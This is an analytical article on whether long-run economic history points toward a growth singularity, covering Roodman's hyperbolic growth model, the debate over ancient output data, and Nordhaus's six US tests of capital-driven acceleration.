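Kremer tested this with population estimates going back a million years. He compared population's growth rate between each pair of dates with its size at the start, rather than fitting a curve to the level of population. Roodman reports that Kremer estimated B at 1.22, with a standard error of 0.112, using data up to 1960. On that estimate, each doubling of population multiplies its growth rate by about 2.3. The 95% confidence interval, about 1.0 to 1.44, excludes exponential growth by a wide margin. But the sample ends just before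 population growth began its long decline. Roodman estimated B for population at only 0.56, using data through 2019 and a different method.

Hanson's *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (2000) described the same history as a series of steps. In the simplest version, world output is the sum of several parts, each growing exponentially at its own rate. If farming starts as a tiny share of output but grows much faster than hunting, total output follows hunting for a long time, until farming becomes the larger part and growth rises to a new, steady rate. Hanson found that a sum of four such parts fitted two million years of data well, as did a more flexible combination of three modes: hunting, farming and industry.

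Each mode grew about a hundred times as fast as the one before. Hanson took this as weak evidence that another mode might appear within a century, with output doubling in days. Two years earlier, in *Long-Run Growth Trends*, Hanson (1998) had suggested a doubling time between one month and four years. A forecast based on two past transitions, from hunting to farming and from farming to industry, can easily change that much.

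Roodman objects that Hanson's equation has no clear causal basis. Taken literally, it implies that industry already existed two million years ago and was growing exponentially from a tiny base. The sequence of modes could still lead to a singularity if each new mode grew a hundred times faster than the last and arrived sooner, because growth would then accelerate without limit. Within any one mode, however, growth would be steady, so a country entering a new mode would at first show a one-time increase in growth.

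### How well the data determine the end date

Johansen and Sornette found that a wide range of end dates fitted the data. When they estimated the date and the exponent together, many combinations fitted almost equally well. They then fixed the date in advance. For world population, curves ending in 2030, 2040 and 2050 all captured the acceleration, though those with later end dates fitted recent data better and early data worse.

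To narrow the range, they added waves that become more frequent as the end date approaches. They fitted this curve to eight versions of the population data, leaving out a few of the earliest or latest points each time. Seven versions gave an end date of 2052, plus or minus ten years, but the eighth, which stopped in 1970, gave a clearly different result. The curve has seven adjustable parameters, so a close fit to a short series is weak evidence that the waves are real.

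Johansen and Sornette also applied the method to the United States, using the Dow Jones stock index extended back to 1790. They rejected most of the fits because the parameters fell outside a range they considered plausible. The best remaining fit had an end date of 2053, close to the date for population, and implied that the Dow would reach 36,000 to 40,000 between 2018 and 2020. The Dow ended 2020 at about 30,600. Stock prices can diverge from output for long periods, so this miss is weak evidence about GDP. But it weakens the case for a shared end date, which Johansen and Sornette had presented as support for their theory.

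They interpreted the end date as a change of regime, not literal infinity, and saw the slowdown in population growth since 1970 as the start of that change. This makes the theory hard to refute, since both acceleration and a slowdown can count in its favor.

### Why least squares is inconsistent here

Least squares fitting finds the curve that minimizes the sum of the squared errors. When researchers fit a curve directly to the level of output, they usually treat the errors as independent. This assumption implies that even if a plague pushes output 20% below the curve, the expected value of the next observation is on the curve. But the survivors start from a smaller economy, and the loss can affect growth for centuries.

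Kremer avoided this problem by predicting growth from the previous observation. But Roodman argues that Kremer's method is still inconsistent, because it ignores how shocks build on each other between observations.

If growth over five years equals s·y^B plus an independent random shock, where y is output, a lucky shock raises expected growth over the next five years by making the economy larger. For example, if B is 0.55 and output ends the first period 30% higher than expected, the expected growth rate in the second period is about 16% higher. Because good luck compounds in this way, very large outcomes over ten years are more likely than a simple bell curve would imply.

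Kremer's method applies the same equation, with the same kind of shock, to gaps of any length between observations. If the equation is right for five-year periods, it cannot be exactly right for ten-year periods. The gaps in Roodman's data range from nine to 5,000 years.

### How Roodman's model works

Roodman wrote the paper in 2020 and posted it on a preprint server in May 2026, with data ending in 2019. The model describes growth over very short intervals and derives the distribution for longer ones from it. The equation is:

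dY = (s·Y^(1+B) + δ·Y)·dt + σ·√(Y·Y^(1+B))·dW

Here dY is the change in world output over a tiny interval dt. The first term is the hyperbolic feedback, in which society reinvests output in the sources of further growth. The second allows for depreciation at a constant rate, in which case δ is negative. The last adds random shocks, and σ sets their size. The variance of W grows in proportion to elapsed time.

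Roodman illustrates the feedback with an economy that has one unit each of labor, capital, skills and technology and produces one unit of output. Doubling the first three doubles output, and doubling technology as well doubles it again, to four. If the economy then adds four units to each input, each rises from two to six and output reaches 36, so output grows fourfold and then ninefold. Standard growth models avoid this acceleration by assuming that technology and population grow at rates that do not depend on output.

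The shocks have a form that makes the equation solvable. If X = Y^(−B), X follows a random process that economists use to model interest rates, and a known formula gives its distribution after any length of time. When B is 1, X is the reciprocal of output. Without shocks or depreciation, X would fall in a straight line, and output would become infinite when X reached zero. Roodman's model therefore extends the reciprocal plot by estimating the exponent and adding random shocks.

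To estimate the parameters, Roodman uses maximum likelihood, which looks for the values that make the observed history most probable:

1. Choose trial values for s, B, δ and σ.
2. Take two neighboring observations, such as world output of $274 billion in 1500 and $350 billion in 1600.
3. Calculate the probability density of the later value, given the earlier value and the 100 years between them.
4. Repeat this for every neighboring pair and multiply the results together to get the likelihood.
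5. Adjust the trial values until the likelihood is as high as possible.

The computer adds logarithms instead of multiplying, which gives the same answer. Roodman also gives less weight to uncertain estimates, so the oldest observations count about a third as much as recent ones.

To compare this method with least squares, Roodman simulated thousands of histories in which the true B was 0.55. The maximum likelihood estimates had a standard deviation of 0.05, compared with 0.136 for least squares. Least squares overestimated B by only 0.019 on average, so its main weakness was imprecision. However, the comparison favored maximum likelihood because the simulated histories came from the model that maximum likelihood assumes.

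### The estimates

Roodman ran the model on four versions of the data. Two began a million years ago and two in 10,000 BCE. For each starting date, one version used annual figures after 1950 and the other used one figure per decade, plus 2019. The standard error of B is in parentheses.

| Start | Data after 1950 | B | Median year of infinite output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million BCE | Annual | 0.52 (0.03) | 2060 |
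| 1 million BCE | Every ten years | 0.63 (0.04) | 2041 |
| 10,000 BCE | Annual | 0.43 (0.04) | 2073 |
| 10,000 BCE | Every ten years | 0.55 (0.05) | 2047 |

Roodman mildly prefers the last version. Starting in 10,000 BCE avoids the period before modern language, when ideas probably spread very differently. Using one figure per decade reduces the influence of business cycles, which could lower the model's estimate of long-run feedback because output tends to fall back toward its trend after a boom.

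The preferred estimate is that output becomes infinite in 2047, with a 95% confidence range of about 16 years on either side. Under the model, the chance that output never becomes infinite is about 1 in 10^69, but that calculation assumes that the equation is correct and will keep holding.

Roodman's tests reject exponential growth in all four versions of the model. Each test refits the model with s set to zero, which removes the feedback, and compares the two likelihoods. A test statistic above 3.84 would be significant at the 5% level, and the preferred version gave 61.7. But the null hypothesis is a single average growth rate for the whole of history, which is not very plausible. The tests do not compare smooth acceleration with acceleration in a few separate steps, as in Hanson's model.

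The estimate of B is fairly robust to some errors in the data. When Roodman lowered all the figures, with the largest changes to the oldest and least certain ones, B fell to 0.49. Raising them in the same way increased it to 0.62. The median end date stayed between 2043 and 2050.

Switching to Bradford De Long's figures had a larger effect on the date. De Long had estimated early incomes from population growth, using the relationship between the two in the nineteenth and early twentieth centuries. Because De Long's series ends in 2000, Roodman cut off the preferred series there too for comparison. The switch lowered B from 0.60 to 0.52 and moved the median end date from 2031 to 2022, which has already passed. AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends* describes growth in De Long's data as roughly proportional to the size of the economy, which would mean a B of about 1. Using a formal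 method matters, since Roodman's estimate from the same source is much lower.

This comparison also shows that the forecast moved later as new data arrived. The preferred series gave a median date of 2031 for the end of the curve with data through 2000, and 2047 with data through 2019.

### Where the model fails

A good model should give accurate probabilities as well as a plausible average path. Roodman calculated each observation's percentile in the distribution that the model predicted from the previous observation. If the model is right, these percentiles should be spread evenly between 0 and 100, and one should not help predict the next.

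Both versions with annual postwar data failed the test for even spread. The two versions with one figure per decade passed it, though Roodman notes that the smaller samples may have made the test less powerful. All four failed the test for independence, including the preferred version (p = 0.007). The errors come in long runs, which suggests the model is missing something systematic.

To test the model on the industrial revolution, Roodman fitted it only to data through 1700 and simulated the next 120 years. Actual output in 1820 was at the 95th percentile of the simulations. When he repeated the exercise for 1870 and 1913, adding the earlier data each time, output was again above the 90th percentile. Growth in the nineteenth century was faster than one would expect from the earlier acceleration.

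Since 1960, however, actual output has landed lower and lower in the predicted range, because growth has not accelerated as the model predicts. Roodman's preferred parameters imply that the world economy should have been growing by about 7% a year in 2019, but it had grown by about 3.5% a year since 2010. The median date of 2047 therefore depends on a starting growth rate well above the actual one. With the same B but a starting rate of 3.5%, the simple hyperbolic equation gives an end date of around 2071.

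Such a large gap is compatible with the model because the model also predicts highly variable growth. At the size of the world economy in 2019, its shocks to growth have a standard deviation of about ten percentage points a year. Yet in Roodman's data, annual growth since 1950 has stayed between about −1% and 7%. The model's shocks get larger as the economy grows, a feature Roodman accepted to keep the mathematics manageable, and this makes a long slowdown look less surprising than it should.

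The version that starts a million years ago has a different problem. It gives early humans a 98% chance of never achieving lasting economic growth. Our ancestors may have been very lucky, but Roodman acknowledges that the model is surely incomplete.

It also does badly on output per person. Roodman tried both the world average and France, which he used to represent the most advanced economies because it has long records. The table compares the results with those for total output and population, again using data starting in 10,000 BCE.

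| Series | B | Median end date, starting from 2019 | Median end date, starting from 10,000 BCE |
|---|---|---|---|
| World output | 0.55 (0.05) | 2047 | 1527 CE |
| World population | 0.56 (0.07) | 2175 | 1831 CE |
| World output per person | 1.70 (0.34) | 2028 | 6822 BCE |
| French output per person | 0.95 (0.26) | 2065 | 6674 BCE |

The last column shows when a typical simulated history would have reached infinity. For output per person, that date is more than 8,000 years ago, but actual incomes barely changed until recent centuries. A model with only one variable cannot easily explain both the long stagnation and the sudden rise. Before the industrial revolution, extra output mostly supported extra people, so a realistic model also needs to track population.

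### The dispute over ancient data

Garfinkel (2020), in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, argued that the evidence for a long hyperbolic trend is very weak. He traced Kremer's population figures for 10,000 to 400 BCE to a single speculative paragraph in an older book. He agreed that growth increased around the industrial revolution, but thought a one-time transition explained the data at least as well as thousands of years of accelerating growth.

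To separate the two explanations, Garfinkel looked at population before 1700, where the data should show acceleration if growth had been accelerating all along. His confidence interval for B ran from about −0.2 to 0.5. It includes zero, so the early data do not rule out exponential growth. They also do little to rule out hyperbolic growth, because the interval reaches almost to Roodman's 0.55.

The AI researcher Paul Christiano replied with a simpler comparison. By standard estimates, world output grew about fivefold between the years 1 and 1700. At the same rate, it would have grown about 13,000-fold over the previous 10,000 years. In Roodman's series it grew 49-fold, so growth must have sped up. But Christiano acknowledged that this conclusion depends heavily on the figure for the year 1. If output only doubled between the years 1 and 1500, the same calculation gives a 100-fold increase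 over the previous 10,000 years, and much of the evidence for acceleration disappears.

Even so, Christiano favored continuous acceleration. A model with three separate growth rates has more parameters, so it should fit better even if it is wrong. It also fits the data after 1500 badly, because growth rose gradually over several centuries. Garfinkel answered that a transition from farming to industry could take centuries, especially as it spread from country to country. He also pointed to large differences between the two kinds of economy in energy sources, education and organized research, among other things. Christiano replied that if many separate factors mattered, they would probably have changed at different times and produced a smooth rise.

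Roodman objected that Garfinkel had often tested the wrong hypothesis. Kremer's theory implied a B of about 1, and Garfinkel tested in parts of the analysis whether the data matched that value. But any B above zero makes growth accelerate and reach infinity at a finite date, so evidence against a B of 1 is not evidence against such a singularity. Garfinkel accepted the criticism and agreed that it matters more whether B exceeds zero.

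Roodman also argued that claims about which curve fits better mean little without a precise account of the errors, because any curve fits if the errors can take any form. But his results gave some support to Garfinkel's view, since the model could not account for the industrial revolution as ordinary random variation. Roodman thought it quite plausible that growth had accelerated in separate episodes, and that all of them might be in the past.

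Philippon found occasional jumps in the pace of productivity growth, which also suggest that growth rises in steps. By contrast, Cold Takes' *A note on historical economic growth* finds that the record of world growth fits continuous acceleration reasonably well, but ambiguously. Because growth before 1700 is so uncertain, most of the reliable evidence comes from one large rise in growth and the slowdown after it, which is too little to establish a general law.

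### What the world record implies for the United States

The world economy can have a feedback loop that individual countries lack. An invention in one country can raise output everywhere, so growth may depend on the number of researchers in the world rather than the size of the US economy. This helps explain why a B of 0.55 can fit world output even though the US record since 1880 rules out feedback that strong within the country.

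World growth also includes catch-up by China and other poorer countries, which can grow quickly by adopting existing technologies. The United States is already close to the technological frontier. World growth could therefore rise for decades without any change in US growth, or slow as fewer countries have room to catch up.

US research data suggest much weaker feedback than the world record does. Under some simplifying assumptions, Roodman converts B into a measure of how the returns to research change as technology improves:

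φ_A = 2B − 1/(2B)

If φ_A is zero, a dollar of research always buys the same absolute improvement in technology. A negative value means it buys less as technology advances. The world estimate of B gives a φ_A of about 0.2, with a standard error of 0.18, so returns have been roughly constant over the past 12,000 years. For the United States between 1930 and 2015, Roodman calculates a value of about −3. At that value, each doubling of technology cuts the improvement from a dollar of research to one-eighth of what it was.

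Putting −3 into the formula gives a B of about 0.15. An economy starting at 3% growth would then be about 220 years from the end date, compared with 61 years when B is 0.55. Even this may overstate the feedback, because the formula assumes that higher output increases every input, including population. US population growth has slowed as the country has become richer. AI could restore the link between higher output and more workers if companies could use their profits to create digital workers, but historical data cannot show how strong that effect would be.

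The record of world growth is more useful for judging how seriously to take the possibility of faster growth. Coefficient Giving's *Could advanced AI drive explosive economic growth?* argues that even someone who trusts none of the detailed models should assign some probability to another large increase, because growth has risen so much in the past. Garfinkel thought that if history contains two great jumps in growth, the chance of at least one more could exceed 50%. But that estimate doesn't specify by when, and a jump to a higher but steady growth rate would not be a singularity.

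A curve fitted to world history would take far too long to show whether US growth is accelerating now. Roodman's preferred series has only 36 observations, eight of them from 1950 or later. The fitted model's median path from 2019 would require world growth of more than 8% a year by 2026. But growth below that path would not refute the model, because it allows for large shocks, and a few years of faster US growth would be only weak evidence for it.

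## Indicators derived from growth theory: Nordhaus's tests

If computers and software can replace workers readily enough, slow growth in the labor force will no longer hold the economy back. Nordhaus used a standard growth model to work out how several statistics besides output growth should change as this happens, then looked for each change in US data. A curve fitted to past output cannot explain what would drive an acceleration, so researchers who rely on one can only look for faster growth.

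The figures below come from the 2017 draft, whose appendices contain the full regression results. Nordhaus published a revised version in 2021, and Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* lists the same six main indicators for it. The published wording is slightly more cautious. Nordhaus now calls the finding that a singularity is not near a "tentative conclusion" and adds that the tests could give early warning of one, according to the introduction reproduced in the blog post *Professor Nordhaus* (2024).

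### The model

Output Y depends on capital K and labor L:

Y = F(A·K, L)

A measures how effective each unit of capital is. All technological progress in the model raises A, so progress is "capital-augmenting": doubling A has the same effect on output as doubling the number of machines. The capital in question is information capital, such as computers and software, and "labor" stands for every other input. People invest a fraction s of output each year, and a fraction δ of the capital wears out:

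change in K = s·Y − δ·K

Output growth is a weighted average of the growth of the two inputs:

g_Y = α·(g_A + g_K) + (1 − α)·g_L

The weight α is the percentage by which output rises when effective capital, A·K, rises by 1%. In competitive markets it equals the capital share, the part of national income that goes to owners of capital.

Whether α rises or falls depends on the elasticity of substitution σ, which measures how readily firms replace one input with the other when their relative price changes. If σ is constant, the capital share follows this formula:

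α/(1 − α) = c·(A·K/L)^((σ−1)/σ)

The left side is capital's income divided by labor's, or the odds of the capital share, and c is a constant. Three outcomes are possible as A rises:

- **σ below one.** The exponent is negative, so the capital share falls toward zero. Labor becomes the bottleneck, and output ends up growing only as fast as the workforce.
- **σ equal to one.** The exponent is zero, so the capital share stays fixed. Growth settles at g_L + g_A·α/(1 − α). With a capital share of 40% and A growing by 1.5% a year, output per worker grows by 1% a year.
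- **σ above one.** The capital share rises toward 100%, and output becomes proportional to A·K. Growth then equals g_A + s·Y/K − δ. Because Y/K keeps rising with A, growth never settles.

In the last case, the growth rate rises without limit, but output remains finite at every date. Aghion and colleagues call this a Type I explosion. *A Finite-Time Technological Singularity Model With Artificial Intelligence Self-Improvement* (2020) notes that Nordhaus's tests do not distinguish this kind of explosion from one in which output becomes infinite at a finite date.

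### The simulation

To see how long the process might take, Nordhaus simulated an economy with a constant workforce, an elasticity of 1.25 and capital that becomes 10% more effective each year. Growth exceeded the range of his chart after about 70 years, and wage growth reached 200% a year in year 80.

The draft does not list the saving rate or the starting capital share, but plausible values reproduce both results. The table assumes a starting capital share of 40%, a capital stock worth three years of output, a saving rate of 24% and depreciation of 5% a year, with continuous compounding.

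| Year | Capital share | Output growth | Wage growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40% | 5% | 4% |
| 20 | 55% | 9% | 8% |
| 40 | 74% | 19% | 15% |
| 50 | 84% | 29% | 23% |
| 60 | 92% | 50% | 40% |
| 70 | 98% | 102% | 81% |
| 80 | almost 100% | 250% | 200% |

In this model, workers' share of income falls toward zero, but their wages still rise rapidly. With a constant workforce, wages grow at 1/σ times the growth rate of output, or 80% of that rate when σ is 1.25.

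The odds formula explains why the early stages are slow. For the capital share to rise from 40% to 80%, the odds must rise sixfold, from 2/3 to 4. When σ is 1.25, the exponent is 0.2, so effective capital per worker must rise by a factor of 6^5, or 7,776. If capital grew by 3% a year and its effectiveness by 10%, this would take 69 years. In the simulation it takes 46, because faster growth raises investment. By then there is about 75 times as much capital, and each unit is about 104 times as effective.

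How long the capital share takes to rise depends heavily on the elasticity of substitution between capital and labor. The next table shows how much effective capital per worker must rise to take the share from 40% to 80%, and how long this takes if effective capital grows by a steady 13% a year.

| Elasticity | Required increase | Years |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 363 million-fold | 152 |
| 1.25 | 7,776-fold | 69 |
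| 1.5 | 216-fold | 41 |
| 2 | 36-fold | 28 |

These starting values are generous. Output grows by 5% a year from the start, well above actual US growth. The 40% starting share is roughly the share of all capital in US income, but the model concerns only information capital. Information-processing equipment and intellectual property made up about 10% of the US capital stock in 2012. At average returns, they would have earned about 4% of national income, or somewhat more because they lose value quickly. For the share to rise from 4% to 80%, the odds must increase 96-fold, which would take about 175 years at 13% a year.

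### Why consumer demand is not enough

Consumers could also raise growth by spending more of their money on the products that improve fastest. Suppose productivity rises by 10% a year in information and not at all in handicrafts, so information becomes cheaper. If demand is elastic, people buy so much more information that its share of their spending rises, and consumption growth moves toward 10%. If demand is inelastic, handicrafts take a growing share of spending and consumption growth moves toward zero. The economist William Baumol described this second case, now called Baumol's cost disease.

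Demand cannot produce a singularity even in the favorable case. Consumption growth is an average of the growth rates of different industries, so it cannot exceed the fastest of them, and buying more information does not speed up progress in producing it. In this example the ceiling is 10%, half of Nordhaus's threshold for a singularity. Spending also shifts slowly. With a demand elasticity of 1.25, a product that starts with 2% of spending reaches only 2.6% after a decade, which adds about 0.06 percentage points to annual growth.

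Nordhaus tested for this effect with data on 89 categories of US consumer spending, going back to 1929 for some. For each period, he regressed the change in each category's share of spending on the change in its relative price, both in logs. A positive coefficient means that categories lost share as they became cheaper, so demand was inelastic.

| Period | Coefficient | t-statistic |
|---|---|---|
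| 1929–1948 | 0.25 | 1.10 |
| 1948–1969 | 0.90 | 2.59 |
| 1969–1990 | 0.06 | 0.37 |
| 1990–2013 | −0.17 | −1.58 |
| 1929–2012 | 0.44 | 2.04 |
| All four subperiods pooled | 0.19 | 2.10 |

The price elasticity of demand is one minus the coefficient, so the pooled estimate implies an elasticity of 0.81, which is significantly below one at the 5% level. But this result depends heavily on the years 1948–1969, and the coefficient for the latest period has the opposite sign, though it is not significant. The regressions also assume that price changes reflect technology and not shifts in what people want.

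Falling prices had mixed effects on information technology's share of spending. Between 1990 and 2012, the relative price of information equipment fell by about 21% a year and its share of spending rose. Video equipment became cheaper by about 11% a year, but its share fell. Nordhaus estimated that, overall, changes in the mix of spending had lowered consumption growth by only about 0.1 percentage points a year.

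### Six tests of the supply side

The model's main predictions concern production. The table lists the six that Nordhaus tested.

| Indicator | Prediction | Nordhaus's verdict | Type of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Elasticity of substitution between capital and labor | Above one | Ambiguous | Regression with standard errors |
| 2. Productivity growth | Rising | Negative | Averages by decade |
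| 3. Capital share | Rising toward 100% | Weakly positive | Regression with t-statistics |
| 4. Ratio of capital to output | Rising ever faster | Negative | Average growth in three periods |
| 5. Information capital's share of all capital | Rising toward 100% | Weakly positive | Shares in three years |
| 6. Productivity outside information technology | Rising, if official data understate progress | Negative | Averages by industry in two periods |

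Only the first and third are statistical tests in the usual sense. For the other four, Nordhaus compared averages or shares without estimating how much they vary by chance, so these tests have no known false alarm rate or power.

### Can capital replace labor readily enough?

The elasticity of substitution between capital and labor determines which of the model's three outcomes applies. Nordhaus estimated it by relating the ratio of capital's share of income to labor's share to the amount of capital per hour worked in US nonfarm business. The estimate depends on an assumption about technology. The table gives standard errors in parentheses.

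| Assumption | 1948–2014 | 1965–2014 |
|---|---|---|
| Technology favors neither input | 1.08 (0.02) | 1.19 (0.04) |
| Technology steadily favors one input | 0.66 (0.09) | 0.83 (0.16) |

Over the full period, the first estimate was significantly above one and the second was significantly below it. When Nordhaus allowed for errors that persist from year to year, the estimates became 1.12 and 0.75, and neither differed significantly from one.

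The second assumption fits the singularity model better, because the model requires technology that steadily improves capital. But under that assumption the estimated elasticity is below one, which prevents runaway growth. The evidence is therefore somewhat less favorable to this route to a singularity than Nordhaus's description of it as "ambiguous" suggests.

Other studies disagree in much the same way. Nordhaus cites one estimate of about 1.25, the value used in the simulation, and another of 0.7 for US manufacturing. In *The Elasticity of Substitution Between Capital and Labour in the US Economy*, Knoblach, Roessler and Zwerschke (2020) compared 2,419 US estimates from 77 studies and found that they differed mainly because of how each study modeled technological change. The two rows in the table differ for the same reason.

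More recent evidence points to a lower value. In *Measuring Capital-Labor Substitution*, Gechert, Havranek and colleagues (2022) collected 3,186 estimates from 121 studies and found an average of 0.9. They attributed this fairly high average to publication bias, to some studies' reliance on differences between countries, and to some studies leaving out the equation for how much capital firms choose to use. Without these problems, the average elasticity would be 0.3.

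An elasticity of 0.3 would reverse the model's prediction. If effective capital per worker doubled and nothing else changed, the capital share would fall from 40% to about 12%. US shares have been far more stable than that, which would mean technology has mostly made workers more effective, offsetting the growth of capital. A rise in the capital share would then need a different explanation from Nordhaus's.

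An estimate for all capital may not apply to computers, so Nordhaus also compared the prices of different kinds of information capital with their shares of the capital stock to estimate how readily they replace other kinds of capital. From 1929 to 2015, the implied elasticity of substitution was 1.57 for information-processing equipment and 3.46 for intellectual property. From 2000 to 2015, it was 0.71 for information-processing equipment and 1.25 for software. These estimates have no standard errors, and they don't measure how readily information capital replaces workers.

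### Productivity and the capital share

The productivity test gave the clearest negative result. US TFP growth rose from the late nineteenth century, peaked in the 1950s and then fell, averaging 1.0% a year from 2000 to 2014. In the simulation, TFP growth starts at 4% a year because capital earns 40% of income and becomes 10% more effective each year.

The capital share looked more like the early stages of the model. Nordhaus counted all income other than pay as capital income and fitted trends to the share from 1948 to 2015. With a single linear trend, the share barely changes, rising 0.03 percentage points a year for the whole economy and falling 0.04 points a year for nonfarm business. When the trend can change in 2000, the slope increases by 0.47 points a year for the whole economy, with a t-statistic of 9, and by 0.42 points a year for nonfarm business.

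Those t-statistics probably overstate the evidence. The capital share moves slowly, so one year's deviation from trend tends to carry over into the next, and 15 years of data contain less information than 15 independent observations. Nordhaus also chose the break dates before running the test, so Christiano's objection to Perron's 1929 break could also be made here.

#### The year 2100 or 100 years away?

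In the simulation, Nordhaus found that growth passes 20% a year at about the time the capital share reaches 80%. In the draft's text, he projects that the US share will reach 80% in 2100, plus or minus 20 years, but in the summary table he puts the wait at 100 years, with the same margin. The date of 2100 matches the calculation, because a share of 40% in 2015 that rises 0.47 points a year reaches 80% in 85 years. The 100 years is a loose rounding. A thread on the Effective Altruism Forum about the published paper, *[Link post] Are we approaching the singularity?*, also uses 2100.

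However, the 0.47 points are the change in slope. Because the earlier trend was slightly negative, the slope after 2000 was about 0.45 points a year, which moves the date to about 2104. For nonfarm business the slope was 0.32 points a year, so a rise from 40% to 80% would take 125 years. The margin of 20 years shows how the date varied when Nordhaus changed the years in the regression, and is not a confidence interval.

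#### Extending a straight line

A straight-line projection gives too late a date when the process speeds up, and the simulation can be used to measure the error. The simulated capital share initially rises by about 0.62 percentage points a year. At that pace it would reach 80% after 64 years, but it accelerates and reaches that level after 46.

The same correction applies to the US figures. In the model, a share that initially rises by 0.47 points a year implies that capital becomes 6.8% more effective each year. The share would then reach 80% around 2080, and growth would pass 20% a few years later. The objection is therefore right, but it moves the date by about 20 years, not 70. Extrapolating output growth in a straight line would produce a larger error. In the simulation, growth rises from 5.2% to 7.0% in the first decade, and a line through those points would reach 20% about 40 years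 too late.

The capital share would give little warning beyond what growth itself provides. In the simulation, the share reaches 60% about 16 years before growth passes 20%, but by then the economy is already growing by more than 11% a year.

#### Other reasons for a rising share

The larger problem is that the capital share can rise for reasons unrelated to automation. Nordhaus's measure includes depreciation, mineral royalties and the income of self-employed people, though part of that income is pay for their work. His measure for the whole economy also includes income from owner-occupied housing. Some researchers attribute much of the increase in the capital share to housing or measurement problems, so Nordhaus treated the estimates as an upper bound. Weaker competition could also raise the capital share, because higher profits count as capital income even if machines have not replaced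 any workers.

The productivity figures also suggest that something besides better capital helped raise the capital share. If all TFP growth from 2000 to 2014 had come from better capital, capital with a 40% share of income would have had to become about 2.5% more effective each year. With an elasticity of substitution of 1.25 and capital per worker growing by 3% a year, the capital share in the model would rise by only about 0.26 percentage points a year, but the measured share rose nearly twice as fast.

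### Should capital rise or fall relative to output?

Nordhaus expected the capital stock to rise ever faster relative to output, because information capital improves quickly and would make up a growing part of the total. The official data adjust for quality, so a more powerful computer counts as more capital. On this measure, private capital instead fell relative to output:

| Type of capital | 1960–1990 | 1990–2000 | 2000–2012 |
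|---|---|---|---|
| All private fixed assets | −0.5% a year | −1.2% | −0.2% |
| Information-processing equipment | 6.4% a year | 5.5% | 3.9% |
| Software | 18.2% a year | 10.2% | 3.2% |

Information capital was growing faster than output, but it was too small a share of total capital to raise the overall capital-output ratio, and the gap between the two growth rates was narrowing.

The Stanford Digital Economy Lab left the capital-output ratio out of its tracker because it is unclear which way the ratio should move. It could rise at first, if some kinds of capital spread before automation raises output much, and fall later, if each unit of capital produces more and more output.

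The answer also depends on how statisticians count capital. In the simulation, if the count ignores quality, the ratio falls by about 2% a year at first and 8% a year by year 70. If the count includes all improvements in quality, the ratio rises by about 8% a year for two decades and then levels off. With one type of capital, the model therefore never produces the lasting, accelerating rise that Nordhaus was looking for, although a shift in the mix toward information capital could cause an accelerating rise for a time.

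Official statistics capture some quality improvements and miss others, so the measured ratio could move either way. The decline in the US ratio is weak evidence against an approaching singularity, and an increase would be weak evidence for one.

### The share of information capital

If information capital were taking over, it should make up a growing part of the capital stock. The data show a mixed picture.

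| Share of private fixed assets | 1960 | 1990 | 2012 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information-processing equipment | 1.8% | 4.5% | 3.7% |
| Intellectual property | 2.8% | 4.6% | 6.4% |
| Both | 4.6% | 9.1% | 10.1% |

Intellectual property includes software, which rose from nothing to 1.6% of the total, and research and development, which reached 3.6%. Nordhaus counted the result as positive but found that the share would not reach 80% within a century. The combined share would take roughly 137 years to reach that level at the average growth rate for 1960–2012, about 1.5% a year, and more than 400 years at the rate since 1990.

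The 80% threshold does not really apply to this test, because in the simulation it refers to capital's share of income. An economy could devote most of its capital stock to computers while still paying most of its income to workers. Computers' share of the capital stock can also rise during an ordinary investment boom, such as a wave of spending on data centers. Judging by Jones's evidence, such a boom would not raise growth for long.

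### Could official statistics be hiding the acceleration?

Hal Varian, then Google's chief economist, argued that productivity was growing rapidly in Silicon Valley but that the official data could not capture it. Statisticians calculate real output by removing price increases from the value of sales. If they overlook improvements in a phone or an app, they overstate its price increase and understate output growth.

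Nordhaus looked for indirect evidence of progress in information technology that official statistics miss. Such progress should show up as faster productivity growth in the industries that use the technology. For example, if airlines buy computers that are improving much faster than the statistics show, official data would understate the airlines' inputs but still count the extra flights, so their productivity would appear to surge.

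Nordhaus compared TFP growth by industry in 1987–2000 and 2000–2014, concentrating on industries with fairly reliable output data. Only computers and electronics stood out, with growth of 7.6% a year over the whole period, but its growth slowed from 11.0% to 4.5% between the two periods. Of the 34 industries and sectors in the table, productivity growth rose in 14 and fell in 20. Data processing and internet publishing had the largest increase, but oil and gas extraction had the second largest, so heavy use of information technology does not explain the pattern.

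This method cannot detect improvements in products that people buy for themselves, because no other industry uses them to produce measured output. In 2002, consumers bought 23% of the information technology sold in the United States, worth about 2.5% of GDP. Nordhaus considered an extreme case in which the statistics understate productivity growth for these products by ten percentage points a year. The draft puts the effect on aggregate growth at 0.025 points, but 10% of 2.5% is 0.25 points, a quarter of measured TFP growth in 2000–2014. Correcting a constant error of that size would raise the growth rate by the same amount every year, so the error could hide an acceleration only if it kept growing.

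Free services are harder to rule out, because GDP mostly counts what people pay for. If the unmeasured benefits of digital services were worth 10% of GDP and grew by 10% a year while GDP grew by 2%, a measure that included both would grow by about 2.7%. The gap between the two growth rates would widen if the benefits kept growing that fast. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab omitted unmeasured productivity from its tracker because regularly updated estimates are hard to find. It plans to add the indicator using GDP-B, its project to measure the benefits people get from goods and services, including free ones.

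### Wages and the price of capital

The forum thread *[Link post] Are we approaching the singularity?* lists two more predictions among Nordhaus's tests: capital should become cheap relative to labor, and wages should grow faster and faster. The 2017 draft includes data on both in an appendix. Apart from computers, capital was becoming cheaper only slowly. Real wage growth fell from 2.0% a year in the 1990s to 1.1% in 2000–2013, the opposite of the prediction.

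The wage prediction depends on treating all workers alike. Nordhaus also considered an economy in which machines can fully replace unskilled workers but not skilled ones. Unskilled wages would then fall along with the price of machines, while skilled wages rose rapidly. If unskilled workers were a large part of the workforce, average pay could stagnate in the early stages of a singularity. Slow wage growth is therefore hard to interpret without separate figures for skilled and unskilled workers.

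### Does failing the tests rule out a singularity?

Hanson, who had modeled history as a sequence of growth modes, read the results differently. His blog post *Failed Singularity Model* discussed an earlier draft, in which the elasticity was not yet one of the six tests. He noted that four of the six predictions had the wrong sign. The best estimates of the elasticity were also below one. Hanson concluded that one particular model of a singularity had failed, and he asked whether anyone could find a simple model that fitted the data better.

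If elastic substitution is the only route to a singularity, the tests are good evidence that none was near in the mid-2010s. But if there are other routes, an economy could be on one of them and still fail most of the tests. In Nordhaus's simulation, the pace of innovation never changes, and growth accelerates only because capital builds up. If automated research sped up innovation, for example, the acceleration might begin in a small software sector and at first have little effect on the national capital share or the ratio of capital to output.

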